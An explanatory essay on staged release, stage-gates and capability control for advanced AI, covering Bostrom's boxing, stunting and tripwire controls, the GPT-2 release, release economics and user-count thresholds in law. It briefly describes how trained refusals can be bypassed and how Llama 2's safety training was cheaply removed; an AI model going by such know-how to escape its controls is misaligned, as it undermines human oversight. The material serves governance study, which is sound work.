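# Staged release and capability limits for advanced AI, scaled to how widely a system is deployed

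## What staged release and capability control are

Staged release means giving a new AI system to a small group first, or in a limited form, and widening access later. Capability control means limiting what a system can do, or what its operator lets it do. Developers often use the two together. A company might open a new model to a few hundred software firms in March with web browsing switched off, add browsing in April, and let in the public in June if nothing alarming has happened. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as alarming, who judges, and whether anyone could still withdraw the model once the public has it.

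Deployment scope is how widely and how deeply people use a system. A chatbot that fifty million people ask for recipes has a wide scope. The same model has a narrow but deep scope if a single bank gives it authority to move customers' money. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), anyone can download and run the model, and the developer no longer knows or controls its scope.

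A stage-gate is a decision point at which a system must meet stated conditions before its scope may grow. For example, a developer might limit a model to 1,000 users until outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to get bomb-making instructions out of it. A launch schedule that sets dates but no conditions has no stage-gates.

Human redirection is the practical ability of people to correct, narrow, replace or withdraw a system after it is in use. Suppose a model that runs on its developer's own servers turns out to give wrong drug doses. The developer can block medical questions that afternoon or move everybody back to last year's model. But if four hundred hospitals have already rebuilt their prescribing around the new model, nobody will want to shut it off, so the practical ability to withdraw it is weaker even though the developer still has the technical means.

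### Cooper's gates and Bostrom's controls

The idea of a gate comes from product development. Robert Cooper, a business professor at McMaster University in Canada, coined the term "Stage-Gate", which first appeared in print in 1988, as he recounts in *The Stage-Gate Model*. He was improving on a 1960s process that drew on NASA's methods, according to his *Perspective third-generation new product processes*. His scheme divides the work from idea to launch into five stages (concept, business case, development, testing, launch) and puts a gate before each. At each gate, the project team presents deliverables that everyone agreed on beforehand, and senior managers judge them against set criteria and choose Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. Recycle sends the work back for another try. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud, where the bets grow as more cards turn face up.

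The analogy with AI is loose, even though the two share vocabulary. Cooper's gates protect the company's own money, while a release gate exists largely to protect other people. The managers who make the release decision may have strong commercial reasons to choose Go. Launch is also Cooper's last stage, followed only by a review, whereas staged release divides the launch itself into stages with gates between them.

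Cooper has since become less attached to strict gates. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, complain that in many firms "getting through the gate" became the goal, and that teams polished slide decks when they should have been testing products. They cite a survey in which only 30 percent of projects approved for development succeeded in the market. They now think gatekeepers should ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed, and otherwise give a "Conditional Go" with quick tests to follow. They also warn that this could create a "perpetual-go machine" in which nobody seriously reconsiders a project after its first approval, so they want live performance data that lets managers call a review whenever results worsen. This is sensible advice for products whose failures are easy to fix, but poor advice for an irreversible step such as publishing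 weights, because the follow-up tests would come too late to change the decision.

"Capability control" has a more exotic origin, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom was asking how people could avoid disaster from an AI far more capable than themselves, and he sorted the possible methods into two families. Capability control restricts what the AI can do. The EA Forum's entry on the subject lists four kinds:

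- boxing, which confines the AI so that it can affect the world only through narrow channels;
- incentive methods, which put it in a setting where behaving well serves its own ends;
- stunting, which limits its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which test for signs of danger and shut it down if they appear.

The other family of methods, motivation selection, tries to influence what the AI wants. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* describes approaches ranging from specifying the AI's goals directly to enhancing a system whose motives are already acceptable. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom argued that either capability control or motivation selection would have to be in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain.

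*Superintelligence 13*, a discussion post on the book, argues that capability control solves very little. Boxing, stunting and tripwires merely stall, because the controlled AI is never used to the full and someone less careful eventually builds one without the controls. The post allows that this may be too pessimistic. The objection seems right as a case against relying on capability control forever, since restricting one system does nothing about the next developer's. It has less force against staged release, where delay is much of the point, provided that somebody uses the delay to learn something.

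[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "As a case against relying on capability control for ever" should read "As a case against relying on capability control for ever, this is sound: a restriction on one system does nothing about the next developer's."]

Today's capability controls are more modest than Bostrom's. A coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks on its own) that can read a firm's code but cannot send email is boxed in a loose sense. A safety classifier, a smaller system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it judges harmful, works a little like a tripwire. Trained refusals don't fit neatly into either of the two families, because training changes what the model is inclined to do but leaves the underlying skill available to anyone who gets past the refusal.

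### Collingridge's dilemma

The reason for tying gates to scope is older than either idea. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His best-known wording, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes his example, the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. The pollution is now common knowledge, but changing the car means changing much else as well.

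Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, and, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in its survival form around it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also identified competition as a cause, because rivals can all end up perfecting the same design instead of looking for a different one.

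Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he focused on making decisions easier to correct. He argued that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at small cost. Genus and Stirling explain that where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since less is lost if they prove wrong.

Gates tied to how widely a model is deployed help the developer learn about the model while it is still easy to change. While a few hundred people use it, the developer can watch it do real work, which laboratory tests only approximate, and a mistake reaches few people. Those users have also had little time to build anything on top of the model, so changing it disrupts little. The gate delays wider deployment until the developer has evidence from this early use. Without a gate, deployment grows because customers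 ask for it, and the model becomes hard to change before anyone has decided to let that happen.

The car also shows the limits of staged release. A trial with a thousand drivers in 1908 would have revealed bad brakes, but not smog, which takes millions of cars. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will also most likely stay hidden in a pilot of 1,000. A small first stage gives little warning of such harms, so much depends on whether people can still reverse the later stages.

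Croy objects instead that being able to change course costs money, and Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. The mistakes might be trivial, and if prediction is impossible, so is estimating what flexibility is worth. Croy answers that ignorance is seldom total. Prediction improves gradually with experience, and once people can foresee serious dangers, they have reason to go slowly. This fairly describes what a good gate would do, though the information that reaches a gate limits how useful it can be.

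### From GPT-2 to the gradient of release

The history of staged release in AI begins with a language model that now looks tiny. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) the company withheld the full model, citing fears of fake news, impersonation and spam, and published a much smaller version. The phrase "staged release" arrived with an update that May. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the full sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the complete 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower figures for the smaller models.)

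*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers reacted largely negatively, and that some said the model was nothing special. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but thought it had handled the release badly by hinting at dangers without backing them up.

During the nine months, four research institutions studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI, which also watched public forums for signs of misuse. In May OpenAI listed the factors it was weighing, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It set no threshold for any of these, so by the definition above, GPT-2's staged release had almost no gates.

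The last step shows the difference. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings might change its plans, and that a detector of machine-written text would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy to be useful. By November its detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI still released the full model. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and in a Cornell survey people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). Other developers had already released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the stages partly to provide a test case. The decision may well have been right. But by then withholding the model could prevent little, and because each stage published the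 weights, OpenAI could not have taken any of them back.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed adding audits to staged release. A neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it over unflattering results.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) went further and questioned whether developers should publish models at all. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file. Shevlane called this structured access. It needs controls on who may use the model and for what, as well as controls on modifying and copying it, because otherwise users will remove the limits on use. His main example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and offered through an API, which lets other software send requests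 to the model. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could watch for violations, cut off users and change the rules later.

In Shevlane's view, GPT-2's release was not structured access. Withholding the larger models was "selective disclosure", and a crude form of it, because the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at harmful tasks. The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate who gets access, and that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology freely but gives them no say in how others use it. The second point is a good one, but the first depends on governments regulating access, and until they do, the developer decides who gets it.

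*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six options for releasing an AI system, ordered from closed to open. Irene Solaiman, who was first author on the GPT-2 report, had by then moved to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows over time | GPT-2 |
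| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data | BLOOM |

Openness makes outside research and auditing easier and control harder, and wider reach raises the chance of harm. The second row differs from the others because it describes movement along the scale more than a place on it. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating is weakest for downloads because users can pass the files on. Staging can fail in the same way. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

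The term "staged release" became vaguer as more companies kept their models on their own servers. According to the forum post *Staged release*, it could now mean offering a weaker version first, admitting only a few users, or leaving out features such as fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data). The post offered only lukewarm support for these practices because new models rarely improved much on the last ones, but it predicted that staging would matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible.

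Staged release became common for the strongest models in 2026. That April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, was recalled the same year.

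## Deciding whether a staged release is worth its cost

When a developer holds a model back, users wait for something that would have helped them and the developer goes without revenue. If Collingridge was right that change gets harder as use spreads, the delay also gives the developer a chance to learn about the model while it is still easier to fix. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests worked out how to weigh the losses from waiting against the value of learning more first.

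### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should develop wild land if the development can't be undone and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the planner replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and approves the road if the total is positive. Henry proved that planners who use this method approve irreversible projects too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

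Fisher (1997) restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* with a two-period model that makes the reason easier to see. Suppose a road is equally likely to turn out next year to be worth 100 or minus 80, and the untouched forest is worth 0. The road's average value is 10, so the ordinary method favours building now. But a planner who waits a year will build only if the road is worth 100, which gives an expected value of 50. The difference of 40 is the option value, and the planner should build now only if the first year of use is worth more than 40. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the averages anyway.

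In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) reached the same rule for business investment, that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the information from waiting is worth.

Waiting has this value only if the planner learns something and, as Fisher points out, can still act on it. A company learns nothing from a six-week pilot if nobody reads the logs, and it can't act on what it learns if it has already promised investors a launch date. The general result can also fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*.

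### A rough test

A developer can make a similar comparison between full release now and a limited stage first. It should stage the release if

p × q × (L − l) > (1 − s) × B × T

where

- p is the chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw;
- q is the chance that the limited stage reveals the flaw, if there is one;
- L is the loss if the flaw comes to light after wide release, and l the loss if it comes to light during the stage;
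- B is the monthly benefit of full release;
- s is the share of that benefit available during the stage;
- T is the length of the stage in months.

The left side is the expected reduction in loss. A stage reduces the loss from L to l only if there is a flaw and the stage reveals it. The right side is the benefit that people miss during the staged release.

Here is an example with invented numbers, with amounts in millions of dollars. Let p be 0.05, q 0.6, L 2,000, l 50, B 100, s 0.2 and T half a month. The expected saving is 58.5 and the cost is 40, so the developer should stage the release. But if the stage takes a month and reveals no more, the cost doubles to 80 and exceeds the saving. Staging also costs more than it saves if q is only 0.3, because the saving drops to 29.25.

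In practice, a longer stage usually reveals more. If the testers have the same chance of finding the flaw each day, a q of 0.6 after half a month rises to 0.84 after a full month. The saving is then 81.9, barely more than the cost of 80. On these assumptions, the best length is about 13 days. Each extra day costs the same but adds less to the chance of finding the flaw, because the testers have probably already found it if they can.

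L is larger when a release can't be reversed. If the developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, L might be only 500, so the saving is 13.5 and a stage isn't worth the trouble. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a flaw will remain in every copy, and L might be 20,000. The same 5 percent chance of a flaw would then justify a hosted stage of about seven months first, even if the extra months revealed nothing new.

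The test adds up gains and losses for everybody, whereas a developer mostly counts its own. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that firms can adopt a risky new technology too fast for this reason. Its example is AI disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. If the developer in the first example bears a quarter of the losses and collects half of the benefits, it will compare 14.6 in losses with 20 in benefits and skip the stage, even though society as a whole would be better off with it.

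I would not trust this calculation much for catastrophes. If one serious flaw in a thousand would cost 10 trillion dollars instead of 2 billion, the average L rises from 2,000 to about 12,000, and the expected saving to about 358. Nearly all of that saving comes from the one-in-a-thousand guess, which nobody knows how to check. The calculation also assumes that a limited stage would reveal a catastrophic flaw as readily as an ordinary one, and at little cost.

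The test also leaves out the value of lessons that carry over to the next model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, gives no general rule in favour of speed or patience, but it does support a pilot when what the firm learns will outlast the current generation of models. For example, a developer that builds better misuse monitoring during a stage will still have it for the next model. Finally, the test doesn't account for changes in what rivals do, and a competitor could release something similar halfway through the stage.

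### Radical optionality

Nobody can estimate p or L with much confidence for a new kind of AI system. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments respond to this sort of uncertainty by regulating lightly now and spending heavily on being able to regulate well later. The Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock both work, lists the essay's four assumptions in its announcement (LawAI, 2026): that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

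Winter and Bullock want reporting and transparency rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, more expert staff and better security for model weights. They expect these measures to slow developers very little, so the main cost would be public money. They think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount and, given the stakes, would accept a 95 percent chance that the money for a given measure achieves nothing.

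This is only partly an argument for staged release. Winter and Bullock oppose a licensing system under which developers would have to prove safety first, because governments predict technology badly and regulation is hard to undo. They cite SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered models costing over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A compulsory release requirement can also be an irreversible mistake if legislators write the wrong threshold into law.

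Still, some of their measures would help a developer that wants to use gates. Delaying the release of a dangerous model works only if nobody has already stolen the weights. Governments also have reason to want early warning because, according to the essay, it would probably have been legal to release a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public without notice.

The paper concedes that officials with more capacity to act might act too soon or abuse their powers, so it doesn't recommend broader emergency authority. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. The test above gives a partial answer for a single release, which is that waiting is no longer worthwhile when another week's delay would do more harm than the information it is likely to produce is worth.

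### The small-steps objection

The forum post *Staged release* was lukewarm about staging, but it predates the models of 2026. In terms of the test above, a small step in capability makes both p and L small, because the public has already spent months finding out what a very similar model can do. The post added that staging would be unnecessary for a developer that did everything else well, including testing for dangerous abilities, leaving a margin for error and monitoring for misuse. It doubted that any developer was doing all of this very well.

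Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

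Some sceptics saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that both models scored near the maximum on many older benchmarks. The version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was much stronger.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker than the evidence on exploiting them. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits, so the partners may simply have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

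The small-steps objection therefore fits GPT-5.5 fairly well but Mythos Preview badly, at least for building attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's testers at AISI, supports this reading. It describes Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, with the significant gains in simulated attacks that take many steps.

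However, the size of the step may not be the right thing to measure. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was on trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that it had crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities became frightening. The forum post had allowed for this exception. A developer should therefore ask what the new model makes practical that wasn't before, even if its benchmark gains are modest.

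### A head start for defenders

The staged release of Mythos Preview mostly gave software firms time to repair their products, a benefit that the simple test leaves out. Anthropic already knew that the model was good at hacking, so the main danger was hardly a hidden flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release.

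Landolt and colleagues model the release as a game in which the developer moves first by choosing how long defenders have the model before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Because attackers have fewer steps, giving both sides the same better model doesn't help defenders and can leave them worse off. Early access does help defenders, because attackers are still using the old model during that time. The direction of this result is plausible, but the figures for each side's abilities come from a panel of language models, so the exact length of early access the paper finds best deserves little weight.

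Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that a head start works only if defenders are protected before public release and before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. In his baseline, capable attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average, a three-month head start works about 57 percent of the time under his assumptions, and a six-month head start about 74 percent.

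Commey's larger worry is that restriction may delay defenders more than capable attackers. A state agency can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains a small software library can do neither. Restriction does hold back casual attackers, who have few other ways to get access. He simulates four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and each comes out best under some assumptions.

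### When delay is the mistake

Delay leaves the volunteer waiting, and it also deprives society of whatever it would have learned from wider use. Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption that speeds up as confidence grows, because some uses may be impossible to reverse if a disaster comes. They find that adoption should sometimes be slower when a technology improves faster, since its potential damage grows with its abilities. But in their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, however few of them use the technology.

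Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the chance of noticing harm in the first period is proportional to how widely people use the technology. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of early adoption. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
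|---|---|---|
| Through use | Go faster | Optimists go slower; pessimists may go faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists go slower; pessimists don't change |

Take a technology that, if harmful, does four times as much harm as good, and count next year's results at 90 percent of this year's. With nothing to learn, a planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If a year of full use would reveal the harm, and the planner could then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to about 39 percent. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the planner should adopt fully if withdrawal is possible, but should start at a little over two-thirds of full use if it isn't. (These figures follow from Gans's payoff expressions; two of the formulas printed in the 2024 draft contain algebra slips.)

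Partial adoption is thus the best choice in Gans's model only when adoption is hard to undo. This result depends on his assumption that half the use gives half the chance of noticing harm. If a flaw tends to show up within the first thousand sessions, a small stage can reveal most of what a wide release would, at a fraction of the risk. His argument is much stronger for harms such as damage to schooling or employment, which may not appear until use is widespread. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy, the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during the pause.

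Delay could also lead to more deaths, if advanced AI would cure diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His calculation counts only people who already exist, and the result would be quite different if it also counted the future generations that an extinction would prevent. In many of the cases he models, he favours reaching the capability quickly but then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to his abstract, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

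## Measuring how widely a system is deployed

To tie a gate to scope, a developer first has to decide what to count. Counting users suits some harms much better than others, though it is the obvious choice and one lawmakers have often made. Suppose a developer caps a new model at 1,000 users, and one of them, an engineer at a power company, connects it to the software that balances the grid. The model's scope has grown enormously, even though the developer has kept to its cap.

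### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

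By then, OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure counts only people who used ChatGPT's search function.

A gate also needs a count of each model's users, because the DSA figure counts only the users of the service as a whole. When OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, the service's user count stays the same overnight, but the new model may go from no users to more than a hundred million. A developer that wants to expand in stages has to start each model's count at zero.

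Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked at the White House science office, drafted an American threshold with more detailed counting rules. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) sets the threshold at 25 million monthly users, averaged over twelve months and added up across a developer's similar products. It counts each person in the US who starts at least one logged-in session or API call in a month. A developer above the threshold whose products minors might use would have to publish a specification of how it intends its models to behave.

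Because the threshold is an average, it takes effect slowly. An app that went straight to 100 million American users would have to stay at that level for three months to reach the average, and its developer would then have another 120 days to publish. That delay may be fine for a transparency duty, but a condition on expansion has to be applied before the expansion happens.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when deciding whether to treat a general-purpose model below the Act's computing threshold as a systemic risk. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that number satisfies only this criterion and does not by itself put the model in the systemic-risk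 class. The count includes registered businesses that could use the model but don't, and it gives a sole trader the same weight as a bank with 20 million customers. Another criterion is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

China's rules for AI companions, in force since July 2026, come closest to a stage-gate. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must file a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But officials review the reports once a year, and an app can grow a lot between reviews.

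The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work a model does. A hundred engineers who each run ten agents for an eight-hour day account for 8,000 hours of use, while 100,000 people who each chat with the model for a minute account for about 1,700. For agents, exposure (sessions, tasks or hours of use) is the better measure.

### Who the users are, and where

The kind of user often matters more than the number of users. Ball's draft covers any developer of a language model designed primarily for children, however few children use it. China forbids companion services from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. Anthropic also limited Mythos Preview by kind of user when it chose which organisations would get it first.

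A company can verify who opened an account, but it is harder to find out who is using it and why. A customer who poses little risk of one kind may also pose more of another. A large hospital, for example, is unlikely to use a model to write malware, but it may well build its daily work around the model and then find it hard to give up.

Most of these thresholds count only people within one jurisdiction. The DSA counts people in the EU, and Ball counts people in the US. Korea counts domestic users, and a foreign AI company that averages a million of them a day over three months may have to appoint a Korean representative, according to the US International Trade Administration. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers generative systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have over a million monthly visitors or users, but its definition does not require any of them to live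 in California.

A developer can also stage a release by geography, launching in one country first. This works better for harms that depend on local language, law or schooling. It does little to limit hacking, because someone in the pilot country can attack a computer anywhere.

### Permissions, domain and dependence

The engineer at the power company changed what the model could do without adding a single user. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer a scale for this, from 0 to 4:

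- 0: the system only answers prompts;
- 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms;
- 2: it carries out plans with several steps, and people check it along the way;
- 3: it works for long periods with authority to take outside actions;
- 4: it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment.

A developer that hosts its model can usually determine the level before launch, because it decides which tools to connect. The levels are only ranks, though, and each includes a wide range of systems. An agent that reschedules dentist's appointments and an agent that pays a company's invoices could both be at level 3.

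Those two agents differ partly in domain. Toh and Jain name biological design, critical infrastructure, defence, aviation, financial markets and mass communication as areas where the same ability can do more damage. The boundaries of a domain are hard to define, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, insurance, healthcare and the like. They argue that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A developer that restricts a general-purpose model by domain will have the same difficulty, because users can move from recipes to drug doses in one conversation.

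None of these laws and drafts directly measures how much other systems depend on a model, although Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users is a rough stand-in. This omission matters because dependence most directly affects whether people can still change course. Dependence can grow even while the number of users stays flat, if existing customers build more of their work around the model.

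A developer could ask each large customer how long it would need to go back to the previous model or move to another supplier. Some customers won't know until they try, so it would be better if some also tested the switch for an afternoon. If, say, a third of them couldn't switch within two days, the developer might hold off expanding until they could. This is more work than counting accounts.

### Public weights

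Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these measures stop working. Ball's definition of a user depends on logged-in sessions or API calls, so a model that 50 million Americans ran on their own laptops would apparently have no monthly users. The developer can't see permissions or domains either, because other people choose them.

Testing the original model also reveals less about what people are using. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B. They conclude that a safety evaluation of the published model does not apply to versions that other people make from it.

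Lawmakers have started to treat the publication of model weights separately from hosted use. Ball's draft would have courts consider how a developer distributed its model, distinguishing open weights from hosted use, and who had material control over the system when it caused harm. California has extended its transparency law to websites that offer model weights for download, according to the National Law Review. These websites are easier to find than the people who download the files. The simplest gate would record whether weights are public as a yes or a no, and require the most evidence for a change from no to yes, because nobody can reverse it.

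### Training compute

Laws aimed at the most capable models often rely on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

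*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and using less of it to stay under the threshold generally produces a weaker model. The number of users, by contrast, is hard to estimate before launch.

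That last objection has less force against a gate, because a developer that hosts a model can decide how many people to admit, whereas a regulator has to forecast how many will use it. Training compute can help to decide which models need gates, but not when to open a gate, because it doesn't change with the number of users.

The usual thresholds may not be very good at picking out capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was almost certainly below those thresholds but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. The o1 models also did better when they had more time to work on a question, so what such a model can do depends partly on how people run it. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, though none of them would exceed the threshold alone.

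The EU's threshold also risks covering too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies, for example those that spend more than a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. Research spending is a sensible way to find the developers whose work needs watching, but it doesn't measure how many people use their models. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models, and a recital to the EU AI Act says the Act's thresholds could take account of how many users a model may affect.

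### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the US, combine several measures into one three-tier scheme. They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to run it, because it is about who may have a given capability, whereas most release frameworks are about what the developer should do.

| | Tier 1: Learning | Tier 2: Exploration | Tier 3: Frontier |
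|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and training | Research and development | The most demanding and consequential work |
| Capability | Limited by design | Substantial | At or near the frontier |
| Who gets access | Anyone, even anonymously | Registered users, with stricter terms for stronger systems | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose |
| Weights | Can be public | Public or restricted | Not public |
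| Records | None required | Users and their usage | Identity, logs and provenance |

The regulator scores a system on four axes. The first is capability, measured by training compute, benchmark results and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests for dangerous abilities should count most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. The second is autonomy, scored on the scale from 0 to 4, where levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3. The third is domain.

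The fourth axis, usage and safety, covers what the developer says the system is for and how safe it has proved to be. A system for general education is a candidate for Tier 1, one for research or development belongs in Tier 2 at least, and one for autonomous operation belongs in Tier 3. A system with good safety evidence gets the widest access its tier allows. If the evidence is missing, the regulator can narrow access or provisionally move the system up a tier.

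The highest score on any axis decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

where the letters stand for capability, autonomy, domain and usage/safety. A low score on one axis therefore can't cancel a high score on another, as it would in an average.

A small tutoring model that explains fractions scores 1 on all four measures, because it is weak, it only answers questions, schooling is not on the list of dangerous domains, and its purpose is education. Anyone may therefore download it. If a school then lets it enter marks, move pupils between classes and email parents all term without supervision, its autonomy rises to level 3 and its purpose now includes autonomous operation, so T = max{1, 3, 1, 3} = 3. The school would need vetting and full logs. A user count or compute threshold would not reflect this change, because the pupils and the model are the same.

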